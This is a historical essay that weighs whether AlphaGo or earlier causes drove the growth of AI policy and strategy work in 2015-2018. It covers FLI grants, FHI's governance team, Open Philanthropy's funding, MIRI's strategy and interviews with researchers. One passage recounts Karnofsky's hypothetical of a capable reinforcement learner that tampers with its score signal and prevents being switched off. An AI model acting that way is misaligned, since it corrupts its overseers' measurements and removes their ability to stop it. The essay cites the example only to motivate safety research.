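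FLI's interest in policy is clearest in its call for proposals, which it released on 22 January (Future of Life Institute, *Grants Timeline*, 2015). The *Grants RFP Overview* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) describes two types of grant. Project grants of about $100,000 to $500,000 could pay for almost any research on making AI more robust or beneficial. Centre grants of about $500,000 to $1.5 million would each fund a new research centre, and FLI wanted these centres to study AI policy, including forecasting.

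FLI gave applicants for a centre three questions:

- Which policies are worth studying? They might be global, national or internal to an organisation, might be mandatory or voluntary, and might apply to software, hardware, projects or individuals.
- How should anyone judge a policy? The suggested criteria included whether others could verify compliance, whether anyone could enforce it, and whether it would stifle useful technology.
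- Which policies do best on those criteria? FLI expected this to take most of the work, since it meant forecasting how AI would develop under each policy.

The first two questions come from *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), a document attached to the open letter and drafted with comments from many others. It treats policy as a short-term subject, alongside jobs, autonomous weapons and liability for self-driving cars. Its long-term priorities are nearly all technical. FLI went further in its call by offering to fund whole policy centres and favouring work relevant to AI far beyond current systems. It expected to spend, very roughly, 50% of the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on education, and 15% on law, ethics and economics.

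The call refers to recent progress only in general terms. It cites the "significant success" of AI research and the letter's argument that this success makes safety research timely. Its policy questions have an older source. Shulman and Armstrong had worried in 2011 about how anyone could check compliance with an AI treaty, and four years later verification was the first criterion on FLI's list.

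### The Oxford-Cambridge centre

Nearly 300 teams applied. On 1 July 2015 FLI announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom's proposal for a joint FHI-CSER centre, later called the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre. This was the most the call allowed for any centre, and about a fifth of the total.

The Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) includes the application's abstract, which promised to "develop policies to be enacted by governments, industry leaders, and others". Bostrom argued that policy had often come after the technology, as with nuclear fission, and that this had created catastrophic risks. He thought safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put in place, so people had to develop them before the technology was feasible.

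This stated case for the centre doesn't depend on any recent result in AI, and would have been equally good in 2011. If preparation takes decades, it makes sense to start early even when the technology is several decades away. But a short abstract might omit something that mattered to the applicants, and reviewers in 2015 may have been more receptive because of deep learning.

FHI was hiring policy analysts as well as computer scientists as soon as the grant came through, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), which mentions *Superintelligence*, not any deep-learning result, as the background to FHI's growth. Cecilia Tilli of FHI said the new interest was allowing policy analysts to enter the field for the first time.

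FLI also funded several smaller policy projects. Peter Asaro was to study who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm, and Heather Roff was to study how to keep weapons under meaningful human control. Seth Baum planned to model the ways people might build superintelligence and estimate how much government safety requirements would help.

### Open Philanthropy in 2015

Open Philanthropy paid for part of FLI's programme. It had named AI risk as a priority cause in March 2015, and its staff then followed FLI's call for proposals closely. Musk's money for this round was capped at $6 million. Howie Lempel, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei and concluded that FLI would have to reject some promising ones. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI that it planned to add at least $1 million, and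 it ultimately contributed $1,186,000.

This money was for the field in general, not policy in particular. In an April 2017 review, Open Philanthropy counted six funded projects on policy and strategy and thought it probably would not have funded them directly, though it had not studied them in depth. The programme was not an obvious response to deep learning either. Open Philanthropy noted that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners, perhaps because strong applicants had withdrawn over the small budgets.

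The experience changed the plans of Open Philanthropy, which until then had thought the field too thin to need a full-time specialist. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015), published in September, reports that interest and the number of projects were growing fast, and that a specialist might now be necessary. Open Philanthropy had therefore raised the priority of AI risk, was considering a full-time hire, and had a contractor, Daniel Dewey, studying what it could fund. Dewey, formerly of FHI, had helped FLI run the competition. These changes came before AlphaGo played Fan Hui in October.

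### The Leverhulme centre

The largest commitment before AlphaGo came from outside the AI-risk groups. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, gave Cambridge £10 million (about $15 million) for a ten-year Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced the grant on 3 December in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*. CSER had developed the proposal, and the centre was to build on the agenda from Puerto Rico.

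Only some of this money was for policy. The centre also covered philosophy, computer science and near-term problems such as autonomous weapons, a broader remit than CSER's focus on catastrophic risk. Its founders did cite recent progress, and Zoubin Ghahramani, the deputy director, pointed to machines with near-human ability at recognising images, translating and driving.

A ten-year, four-university proposal is unlikely to have been prepared in the eight weeks between Fan Hui's defeat and the announcement, even if someone at DeepMind had disclosed the result early.

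Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the centre to hire an executive director first, who would start the following October, and then to fill most research posts, about ten, from April 2017. A job that opened more than a year after AlphaGo became public could therefore have been planned before then. CSER also planned to hire an AI policy researcher in spring 2016, and announced this before anyone outside DeepMind's circle knew how good AlphaGo was.

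### Grants and hiring after AlphaGo

Open Philanthropy made its biggest decision about AI soon after the match in Seoul. In its annual plan, published on 29 April 2016, it made AI risk a major priority for the year, a week before Karnofsky set out the case at length. Dewey would work on the cause full-time, and both Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, a senior researcher, would spend significant time on it. Open Philanthropy accepted that this would slow its other work, including choosing new causes.

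The timing is partly accidental, because this was a yearly plan and Open Philanthropy had announced on 23 February that the plan would be late.

Open Philanthropy's plan for policy, set out in the longer post on 6 May, was modest. It wanted institutions with policy expertise to consider different ways that transformative AI might arrive, and how governments, companies and researchers should respond. Technical research was much further along; on policy, Open Philanthropy was still having initial conversations about which questions mattered most, so that it could find people to fund later. Karnofsky also worried that paying people to discuss the misuse of AI would give them a reason to attract attention, and so encourage premature regulation. He was willing to fund careful analysis of whether governments should act, even if the answer for the foreseeable future was that they shouldn't.

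The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was meanwhile spending the money it had won in 2015. According to its *Annual Review 2016*, it hired Miles Brundage in 2016 as policy research fellow for the strategic centre. Carrick Flynn of FHI and Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, also set up a Global Politics of AI Research Group, which had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers by the end of the year.

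Brundage helped organise the centre's workshop on "bad actors and AI" in February 2017, with people from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The workshop led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a widely read report published in February 2018. Its subject also predates AlphaGo, since Bostrom's 2015 application listed "bad actors", such as irresponsible governments, as one of two dangers.

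In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1,620,452 in general support. FHI was then spending about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants that arrived irregularly and in large amounts. It planned to add £1 million of the new money to its reserves of about £327,000 and spend the rest on junior staff. Larger reserves would let it make job offers without waiting for the results of grant applications. Open Philanthropy (2017) cited Bostrom's work, especially *Superintelligence*, as a main reason for the grant, and listed FHI's limited experience with policy analysis and advocacy among its reservations. This suggests that it was not funding FHI only for policy advice.

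FHI launched the Governance of AI Program in the last quarter of 2017, under Bostrom and Dafoe. *Governing AI* (Creighton 2018) describes it as the main research programme to grow out of the strategic centre founded in 2015. Its researchers studied China's AI strategy, relations between companies and governments, and races to develop AI. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant paid for part of the programme. In 2018, the programme's successor, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), thanked Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and FLI for their funding. All three had put money into AI risk or AI's long-term effects by the end of 2015.

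The much larger commitment came in July 2018. Open Philanthropy's grant write-up, *Future of Humanity Institute*, records awards to the institute (FHI) of up to £13,428,434 over three years, some of it conditional on successful hiring. The money was for AI, biosecurity and broader research on humanity's future, and the Governance of AI Program was one of three main beneficiaries. By then, more than two years after the match in Seoul, FHI had a policy team with published work.

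Career advice changed more gradually. 80,000 Hours, an Oxford charity that advises people on careers that do good, had published a profile of AI-risk research by December 2015. Guides aimed specifically at policy came later, such as Flynn's 2017 blog post on careers in AI policy and strategy, which Perry and Uuk drew on. By then the centres had jobs to offer, so a guide would have been more useful than in 2014, regardless of how much AlphaGo had raised interest in the subject.

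### Spending on strategy and technical work

The best yearly figures come from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Sebastian Farquhar with a public spreadsheet. The spreadsheet lists programmes at universities, charities and companies, with each programme's field and estimated budget for each year from 2014 to 2017. Farquhar tried to count money in the year when people did the work, which could be well after the funder announced the grant. He included only work explicitly aimed at existential risk from superintelligent machines, so the figures leave out near-term AI policy.

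Adding up the rows gives these totals, in millions of dollars:

| Field | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Technical safety | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.65 | 5.67 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.39 | 2.26 |
| Strategy as a share of the total | 46% | 28% | 23% | 21% |

Many of the entries are rough. Farquhar calls the 2017 column "a very loose guess". The spending figures for DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI are based on conversations about how many researchers worked on safety, at an assumed $300,000 each. The spreadsheet marks the budget of the Global Politics of AI group as a guess, and the only source it lists for FHI's own strategy work, the largest item in that field, is a conversation. The growth in strategy budgets in 2016 is also uncertain, because AI Impacts puts it at about 20% but the budgets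 in the rows add up to an increase of about 60%.

Spending on strategy rose every year, but technical work grew much faster until 2016. Policy's share of the money was therefore falling, which counts against the idea that AlphaGo turned the groups from technical work to policy. The company figures exaggerate the gap, because a researcher who moved from a charity to DeepMind counted for far more spending. Even without the three companies, technical spending more than tripled between 2014 and 2016, while strategy spending less than doubled. Farquhar suggests that strategy lagged because nobody had a clear way to train people for it.

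The strategy row also includes a lot that isn't AI policy. All of the 2014 figure was FHI's "macrostrategy", which ranged from the ethics of the far future to why we see no aliens. Without macrostrategy, the figures for 2014 to 2017 are 0, 0.13, 0.80 and 0.84. Spending on AI strategy itself thus rose sixfold in 2016, the year of the Lee Sedol match, as the milestone explanation predicts.

But nearly all of the money behind the jump had already been promised. Of the $0.80 million in 2016, $0.50 million was for the Oxford-Cambridge centre and $0.28 million was for smaller projects that FLI had chosen in July 2015. The remaining $0.02 million was a guess for the Global Politics of AI group. Farquhar assumed that FLI's ordinary grantees spent nothing in 2015 and 37% of their money in 2016, because universities take months to process a grant. That delay is largely why the jump appears in 2016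 rather than 2015.

In the 2017 forecast, by contrast, nearly all of the growth in strategy was in FHI's macrostrategy, which Farquhar expected to rise from $0.70 million to $1.30 million. Some of this may have been AI policy, since FHI was planning to do more of it, but the figure doesn't show how much.

### Whether the later growth needed AlphaGo

Most of the growth in 2016 would probably have happened even if AlphaGo had lost to Fan Hui. FLI had chosen its grantees and the Leverhulme Trust had funded its centre before AlphaGo's win was public. The hiring that followed was slow because universities take a long time to recruit.

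The growth from 2017 onwards depended more on Open Philanthropy, which was expanding across its causes. It had spent 2015 mainly on hiring, roughly doubling its staff, and planned to focus on grantmaking in 2016. It hoped to recommend at least $10 million each for criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity, none of which was related to AlphaGo. Because Open Philanthropy was growing so quickly and already had a specialist working on AI risk, it would very likely have given more to groups like FHI even without AlphaGo.

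The Future of Life Institute's second call for proposals, in December 2017, also shows continuity. *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) opens with "significant recent success" in AI and then returns to the open letter of 2015. The case for the programme was nearly the same as before, even though all of AlphaGo's victories had happened by then.

Some of the evidence is consistent with AlphaGo having had an influence. Volunteers don't have to wait for a grant, so the thirty or more who joined the Global Politics of AI group in 2016 could have been responding to that year's news. FHI also planned to make strategy "an even stronger focus" in 2017, with more research on scenarios in which AI arrives unexpectedly soon. One would expect this if its researchers' timelines had become shorter, or if they at least took short timelines more seriously. But FHI was also hearing from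 more governments by then, which could have encouraged it to expand whatever its researchers thought of AlphaGo.

Open Philanthropy is the most important uncertain case. In September 2015 it was considering one full-time hire for AI risk. By the end of April 2016 it had made that hire, and two senior people, including its co-founder, were spending a large part of their time on the cause. Between those dates, DeepMind announced AlphaGo, which then beat Lee Sedol. Open Philanthropy was already moving toward more work on AI risk, but the dates can't show whether it would have gone as far without AlphaGo.

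## What the people who made the decisions said had moved them

Holden Karnofsky gave the fullest account of why anyone in these groups changed course. He mainly credited experts' responses to a book and a conference, and to a lesser extent deep learning, but didn't mention AlphaGo. Allan Dafoe, who built FHI's governance team, said almost the opposite, that AlphaGo ended his years of putting off work on AI. Both accounts could be accurate, because Karnofsky had to work out whether the danger was real, while Dafoe had long thought AI would matter enormously and had to decide when to start working on it.

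People's memories of their own motives get neater with time, so it matters how soon after a decision they explained it:

| Person | What they did | When they explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Made AI risk a major priority at Open Philanthropy, April 2016 | May 2016 and later that year |
| Miles Brundage | Joined FHI's strategic centre, 2016 | June 2017 and October 2024 |
| Allan Dafoe | Contacted Bostrom after AlphaGo's debut, 2016 | May 2018 |
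| Ben Garfinkel | Became a researcher under Dafoe, around 2016 | 2019 or later |
| Anders Sandberg | Worked at FHI throughout its policy turn | 2024 |

Only one of the five, Karnofsky, explained a decision within weeks of making it. Bostrom's and MIRI's talks and plans from 2016 and 2017 show how they treated AlphaGo at the time.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from people who later became part of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and time. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls that he found the idea fascinating and followed its basic logic, but felt unqualified to judge it. He looked at who else believed it and found almost nobody with impressive credentials. He inferred that the real experts had strong counterarguments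 and weren't bothering to give them. MIRI's staff also made a poor impression, because they seemed to think they might build general AI themselves, well ahead of anyone else.

In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of MIRI that included his guess at the experts' counterargument. MIRI assumed that a powerful AI would be an "agent", a system that acts on the world to achieve goals. Karnofsky thought it could be a "tool", which works out an answer and leaves people to decide what to do with it. A route planner, for example, finds the fastest way to the airport but doesn't drive the car. His friends in technical jobs found the idea intuitive, and no MIRI supporter he spoke to had a good explanation of why agents were more likely.

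He began to doubt his theory about the experts after moving to San Francisco in 2013. He met people there who worked in AI, and got the sense that their colleagues mostly weren't interested in MIRI's questions, or avoided them for fear of looking unserious. Those colleagues didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger. In January 2014 he and his own colleagues began a brief inquiry and talked to a few AI researchers. That June he wrote that his best guess was that people were failing to act on a problem where action might help. If so, he hoped to make it a priority.

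The June statement is a useful check on Karnofsky's memory, because he made it before *Superintelligence* came out and it shows he was already leaning toward the cause. Even so, he says the book and the general reaction to it caused his "most dramatic update". He had skimmed it in advance, thought its message very similar to MIRI's, only clearer and more careful, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", meaning that it may be hard to give a machine objectives that match human values. Karnofsky didn't find the published criticisms compelling, and none of the AI researchers he saw used his argument about tools. His friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

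So the reaction to the book changed his mind more than the book did. He had known the arguments for years, but in 2014 he learned that the experts had no rebuttal. He paused the inquiry until colleagues could attend the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, and their reports settled the matter for him. He thought the open letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of *Superintelligence*.

Karnofsky next lists deep learning, as one of several lesser factors. He had guessed that programmers would generally be able to see how an AI reached its conclusions, and that tools would be easier to build than agents. Both guesses seemed less likely to him as he learned about deep learning and reinforcement learning. A trained neural network's reasoning is very hard to read, and reinforcement learning may well produce an effective agent sooner than an effective tool. He had recognised these possibilities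 before but thought them unlikely, and says that "seeing the excitement" about the two methods changed his mind.

The milestones did affect Karnofsky's thinking, because he learned from them what kind of machine people were likely to build. This differs from the usual explanation, which is that the milestones shortened people's timelines. He would have learned as much about the likely kind of machine from the Atari program as from AlphaGo, and he had drawn his main conclusion by early 2015, a year before AlphaGo was public.

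Karnofsky's account deserves a good deal of trust because it includes the embarrassing admission that he spent years misreading the silence of experts. But it is also more flattering for him to have changed his mind through patient inquiry than through headlines. And he couldn't easily have noticed if the milestones had influenced him indirectly, through AI researchers who took *Superintelligence* seriously partly because their own methods had suddenly begun to work.

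Karnofsky already believed in the risk in early 2015, but that wasn't enough for him to make it a priority. He worried that everyone else had changed their minds too, and that the field no longer needed his money. Over that year, his colleagues' work on FLI's competition and Dewey's study of the field made the cause look more attractive. He says he also "significantly changed" his mind in 2015 about how soon transformative AI might arrive, so AlphaGo is unlikely to have caused that change.

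### The case for the priority in May 2016

AlphaGo does appear in Karnofsky's post of 6 May 2016, which lists Go as evidence of recent progress, alongside image recognition, speech recognition and the spread of deep learning to new tasks, such as describing a picture in a sentence. Dewey compiled the list with help from technical advisers, who judged what had impressed AI researchers. They left out self-driving cars and IBM Watson's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which might have seemed more significant to outsiders. AlphaGo therefore made the list on technical grounds. But Karnofsky adds that it is "debatable" whether the result should have surprised anyone, given how much money and hardware DeepMind had put into it.

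Karnofsky gave far more weight to conversations with three friends who did AI research: Chris Olah, and Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had joined him in the 2013 discussion with MIRI. They were drawing up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do and that AI researchers hadn't managed to reproduce. Transformative AI would be a long way off if machines needed a separate breakthrough for every human ability, but perhaps not if a few general methods could supply most of them. The list didn't look especially long, and it seemed that many of the problems might share solutions. Karnofsky thought that perhaps one to three more advances as general as deep learning could be enough.

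AlphaGo supports this argument as another case of deep learning doing well at something new, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Karnofsky says his estimate of at least a 10% chance within 20 years would have been lower if the list of problems had been longer and more varied, or if his advisers had thought it less likely. He admits that the advisers were early in their careers, close friends of his, and not representative of the field.

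He also says that without the estimate, AI risk would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but a lower priority. By his account, then, recent progress helps to explain why two of Open Philanthropy's senior people were spending so much of their time on AI by the spring of 2016. That progress was in deep learning as a whole, as three people who worked on it understood it.

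None of this leads directly to policy. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky explains that his biggest reservation had been whether anyone could do useful work so far ahead of the technology. He had given weight to the argument that AI would have changed so much by then that today's technical work would be irrelevant. The chance of transformative AI within 20 years weakened this concern, as did a series of conversations that turned up technical problems he thought worth studying however long the technology took to arrive.

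Karnofsky illustrated one of these problems with DeepMind's Atari player, which learns to get the highest score it can. A far more capable system with access to the real world might find that it could tamper with the signal that reports its score and stop people from switching it off. The milestone helped him explain a technical danger, and the remedy was technical research. He said only that he "preliminarily" felt there was useful policy work to do.

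Karnofsky argued for policy work on a different basis. He was most interested in "misuse", in which a government, terrorists or some other group uses transformative AI for its own ends. He also thought that AI risk had already attracted enough attention to make premature regulation a danger, which was part of his case for funding careful analysis. On this reasoning, publicity such as AlphaGo's can create a need for policy work even if it doesn't change anyone's timelines. But Karnofsky blamed part of the problem on efforts to raise the profile of AI risk, and he had already seen alarming coverage of those efforts.

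AlphaGo could also have influenced Karnofsky indirectly, through the researchers Open Philanthropy consulted. In the couple of months before the post, it asked 35 AI researchers for their views, deliberately looking for sceptics, and spoke to 25. About three-quarters of the conversations were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. Karnofsky found fewer strong sceptics than he expected and became slightly more positive about the plan. These conversations happened around the time of the match in Seoul, so some researchers may have been more open to talk of powerful AI than they would have been a year earlier. A few well-known people he suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk, which would also have made the responses less sceptical overall.

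A year later Open Philanthropy still had no clear plan for policy. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) told an audience of effective altruists that they had historically given less attention to "strategic risks", which come from how governments and companies react to the prospect of powerful AI, for example by racing each other or starting a war to stop a rival from getting ahead. Dewey wanted professional strategists who understood geopolitics, the history of technology and machine learning, but said that Open Philanthropy wasn't sure how to build such a field, because no academic discipline already contained the right people. Technical safety was easier because Open Philanthropy could fund professors and students who were already in machine-learning departments.

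Dewey didn't appeal to AlphaGo, and Shulman and Armstrong had already made his argument about races in 2011. He also repeated Karnofsky's forecast almost unchanged, giving transformative AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He explained that he named a year so that he wouldn't keep saying "20 years" as time passed. If AlphaGo had changed Open Philanthropy's view of how soon transformative AI might arrive, the forecast would probably have moved in the year after the match.

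### Dafoe, Brundage and Garfinkel

The best evidence for the milestone explanation comes from Dafoe. Before 2016, he often talked to friends about AI and the future of humanity, and told them not to worry because machines were still worse than people at Go. He reasoned that if a computer couldn't win a two-player game with clear rules and no hidden information, it was some way from writing better poems or leading a country. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, that Go was his "canary in the coal mine". He had planned to work on AI once he had tenure, but when DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, he decided it couldn't wait and got in touch with Bostrom.

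Dafoe had chosen Go in advance as a warning sign. When the sign appeared, his timelines got shorter and he changed what he was doing. This is a very clear example of a milestone changing someone's work, and it mattered a great deal because the team he went on to lead became FHI's largest.

His interest in the subject predated AlphaGo, though. As an undergraduate he had followed the chess matches between Garry Kasparov and IBM's Deep Blue, and a chart in a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil persuaded him that very powerful computers would arrive within a hundred years. He looked for a way to study AI throughout his degree, then started a doctorate in science and technology studies at Cornell to do so, but the department's approach to technology didn't suit him. He moved to political science and became absorbed in questions of war and peace between great powers.

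By 2016 he was therefore a specialist in international politics who meant to work on AI eventually. AlphaGo led him to start sooner, by an unknown number of years. He was already headed toward policy, because someone with his training was very unlikely to respond by writing proofs about machine learning. FHI already had money for a strategic centre and was recruiting, so it might well have found someone else to run a governance team, though perhaps later, and perhaps someone less suited to it.

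Wiblin also asked Dafoe why so many people had become interested in AI strategy, and suggested AlphaGo and *Superintelligence* as possible reasons. Dafoe agreed that both had been very important, though the question was a leading one. He thought the book had made people aware of the dangers, and AlphaGo had made them aware that AI could transform the world. His own explanation was that strategy had grown for the same reasons as technical safety, but about two years later, because AI researchers could see the problem sooner than social scientists and officials could. Several people at the Asilomar conference had said much the same to each other, comparing strategy in early 2017 to technical safety at the time of the Puerto Rico conference. If that is right, strategy would have grown rapidly in about 2017 even if AlphaGo had lost.

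Brundage is a good comparison because he knew AlphaGo well, so it was especially likely to influence his career. The day before the match with Lee Sedol began, FLI published his *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), which discussed what the defeat of Fan Hui meant for the field. But in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017), a June 2017 interview, he said he had moved gradually from energy policy to AI policy over the previous few years because AI seemed more neglected and its effects could be very large.

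In October 2024, Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he had decided "around 12 years ago" to devote his life to something like OpenAI's mission of making sure that general AI benefits everyone. That points to 2012, but the date is too approximate to show whether he decided before or after AlexNet. It does agree with what he said in 2017, seven years closer to the event.

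The worry Brundage described in 2017, that competition would lead companies and countries to skip safety measures, was also an old one, and he cited FHI's 2013 race model. One of his rough ideas was to give developers access to the latest breakthroughs or computing power only if they accepted safety monitoring. He thought the Puerto Rico conference had drawn a lot of attention to the subject, and that *Superintelligence* had given people a vocabulary for safety and a single work to point newcomers to. He thought AI policy still had no equivalent.

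Garfinkel's account is the most casual of the three. In *Fireside Chat* (Anderljung and Garfinkel), he says he had begun to doubt whether the philosophy of physics was a useful career and had become interested in effective altruism. Dafoe was looking for researchers, and Garfinkel took the chance because the work seemed important and few people were doing it. He accepts that there was "an element of randomness". He mentions AlphaGo only when describing the mood around 2016, when it "had just come out" and *Superintelligence* had already persuaded many people concerned with the long-term future to focus on AI.

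Garfinkel took a job with Dafoe, who was there because of AlphaGo, so the match influenced his path indirectly. A recruit can truthfully explain why he joined without mentioning the match, even if the job opened up because of it. The same applies to many later arrivals, since most people join a field because somebody offers them a post in it. Markus Anderljung, who interviewed Garfinkel and also worked for Dafoe's centre, came to it from management consulting and community organising, and saw AI governance as one of several useful areas.

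Garfinkel also says that by November 2018 many people in the field had changed their reasons for working on AI and had published very little about the change. Early recruits often had in mind the scenario from *Superintelligence*, in which AI becomes vastly more capable within days or weeks. Later they were more likely to expect gradual change, or to worry about the effects of AI on democracy. This should lower confidence in anyone's memory of the period, including Garfinkel's, because people may describe their later reasons instead of their original ones.

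### FHI's founders and its recruits

Sandberg joined FHI long before these recruits and wrote his history of the institute long after they arrived. He calls it an "oral history" and warns that it will be neither unbiased nor complete. He attributes the turn to governance to deep learning and to the limits of technical safety. He gives no exact date for the second reason, but places it between the centres that opened in 2016 and Dafoe's arrival in 2017. Yet a few people at FHI had already pointed out the limits of technical safety in their 2013 race model, and Sandberg writes that FHI noticed the danger of races early on. Perhaps the idea spread from them to the rest of the institute over the next few years.

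Sandberg also says that in FHI's early days its researchers were somewhat unusual in thinking that AI could transform the world in the not-too-distant future, and he thinks that progress in the 2010s went some way toward proving them right. This may explain why founders and recruits talk about AlphaGo so differently, since people who expected fast progress have less reason to change their plans when they see it than people who didn't. Dafoe expected AI to matter eventually but had been counting on having more time.

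These accounts are also subject to a selection effect. Anyone who worked on AI risk before 2012 must have found the arguments convincing without a deep-learning milestone, because there hadn't been any. Those who joined in 2016 could have come for the arguments, the results or a job. The founders' silence about AlphaGo is therefore weak evidence about how the groups grew, and a recruit's enthusiasm for it is little help in explaining why the groups wanted policy staff.

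Hindsight can also bias these accounts. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), which marks ten years since the match, describes AlphaGo's win as the start of AI's "modern era". The win has become the natural landmark in stories about 2016, as Garfinkel's remark shows, and people may now give it credit that they wouldn't have given it then. That gives more weight to Brundage's failure to credit it in 2017, and is a reason for some caution about Dafoe's account. But Dafoe's account is specific, he gave it within about two years, and people do remember details like having reassured their friends.

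### Shorter timelines without a turn to policy

Many people in the AI-risk groups took AlphaGo as a sign that AI was moving fast. A week after the match, Victoria Krakovna, an FLI co-founder who worked on machine learning, told Conn (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, that AI was progressing faster than even many experts had anticipated. She said that DeepMind had combined existing methods, so general AI might need fewer new breakthroughs than people had believed. She drew no conclusion about governments, and FLI had already offered money for AI policy centres more than a year earlier.

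MIRI is the clearest example of a group that accepted the point about timelines but still did not choose policy. When DeepMind announced Fan Hui's defeat, a commenter on the forum LessWrong reported, in a thread titled *AlphaGo* (2016), that Yudkowsky thought it was "a big deal". That August, five months after the match in Seoul, MIRI said its priorities were to continue its mathematical research, start a new programme on machine learning, work with other researchers and hire more staff.

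The following spring, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) went further, reporting that its senior staff had concluded that general AI was likely to come sooner than they had thought. AlphaGo was one of four reasons they gave. The others were that AI research had become more exciting and better funded, that scholars and leading companies were taking general intelligence seriously as a goal, and that the companies pursuing it showed clearer signs of making money. The staff didn't agree on a forecast, but on average they gave general AI a moderately higher chance of arriving before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier.

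MIRI concluded that it should build closer relationships with existing organisations, especially OpenAI and DeepMind, because new ones would have less time to become important if general AI came soon. It also decided to shift its research toward systems that resembled current machine learning. MIRI said it had already been moving in both directions for other reasons and would now move faster. Its executive director, Nate Soares, was to spend more time on research and less on broad communications. MIRI planned to aim its 2017 outreach mainly at AI companies, other safety researchers and funders.

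Short timelines can even be an argument against some kinds of policy work. Negotiating a treaty or setting up a regulator takes years, and someone who expects general AI in fifteen years might reasonably choose to talk to the few companies that could build it instead. Dafoe and MIRI both came to feel that there was less time than they had thought, but Dafoe went to Oxford to study world politics while MIRI did more technical research. Their earlier work predicts these choices far better than AlphaGo does.

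By December MIRI had a longer explanation of how it thought things could go well, which worked backwards from a good long-run future and asked at each stage what would most likely have brought it about (MIRI 2017). Humanity would need a stable period to make its biggest decisions carefully. Before that, somebody would have to end the period of acute danger, probably with a technology that an early general AI had helped to develop. That AI would have to be safe, with no more ability than the job required. The project that built it would have to be trustworthy, have enough of a lead over its rivals to spend time on precautions, and deeply understand how the system worked. MIRI chose to work on the last step, steering researchers toward designs that people could understand. It planned to hire about ten more research staff over two years, mostly software engineers.

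MIRI had thought hard about competition, since its plan depended on a careful project being ahead. But it hoped that such a project would win, whereas Dafoe and Brundage were looking for ways to get competitors to cooperate. The difference goes back to MIRI's choice of technical work in 2013, which it made again after AlphaGo. In 2024, MIRI described 2017 to 2020 as a period of new, engineering-heavy alignment research, which matches what it had said at the time.

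Yudkowsky rejected the idea of waiting for a milestone at all. In October 2017 he published an essay arguing that there would be no "fire alarm" for general AI, no event after which everyone would agree that it was time to act. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion: "You can either act despite that, or not act." His argument implies that he did not think AlphaGo had been such an alarm.

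OpenAI's founders reacted to DeepMind by starting a competitor. They announced OpenAI in December 2015, before AlphaGo was public, and their funders committed $1 billion. In May 2015, Sam Altman had argued in an email to Elon Musk that people were almost certain to develop powerful AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google, which had owned DeepMind since 2014, got there first. The email came out years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

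In a February 2016 email, a few weeks after the news that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, Musk told his OpenAI co-founders that DeepMind was obviously making major progress and that this was causing him great stress. He wanted OpenAI to pay whatever it took to hire the best researchers. Musk had paid for most of FLI's 2015 grants, including those for policy, but by May 2016, as Karnofsky noted, he was putting his time and significant funding into OpenAI. Musk, the best-known donor in the field, thus seems to have moved toward building AI because he was worried about DeepMind's progress.

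Bostrom connected AlphaGo with governance in a January 2017 talk, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*. His slides open with the question of what would happen if someone developed AI with human-level general ability. They then quote Lee Sedol, first predicting that he would win by a near landslide and later, after his third defeat, saying "I kind of felt powerless". The next slide gives the answer to the opening question, "Superintelligence". The match shows how quickly an expert can go from expecting to beat a machine to being unable to.

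In the rest of the talk, Bostrom discusses what people should do and doesn't mention AlphaGo again. He names three tasks: building intelligence, finding methods of control that still work as AI becomes more powerful, and solving "the AI governance problem". He spends most of the remaining time on openness. If developers keep their methods secret, he suggests, the leader might be a couple of years ahead of the next project. If they share a great deal, the lead might be a few months, and if they share everything it disappears. But making an AI safe may take significant extra work after the AI is otherwise finished, or may make it perform worse at first, and a developer with no lead can't accept either without falling behind.

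Bostrom recommended openness for the time being and preparing for a more cautious approach later. Leading groups that trusted one another would pool their research, hold back dangerous findings until it was safe to share them, and credibly promise to share the benefits. This reasoning is close to that of the 2013 race model, and he could have given the same advice if AlphaGo had lost to Lee Sedol.

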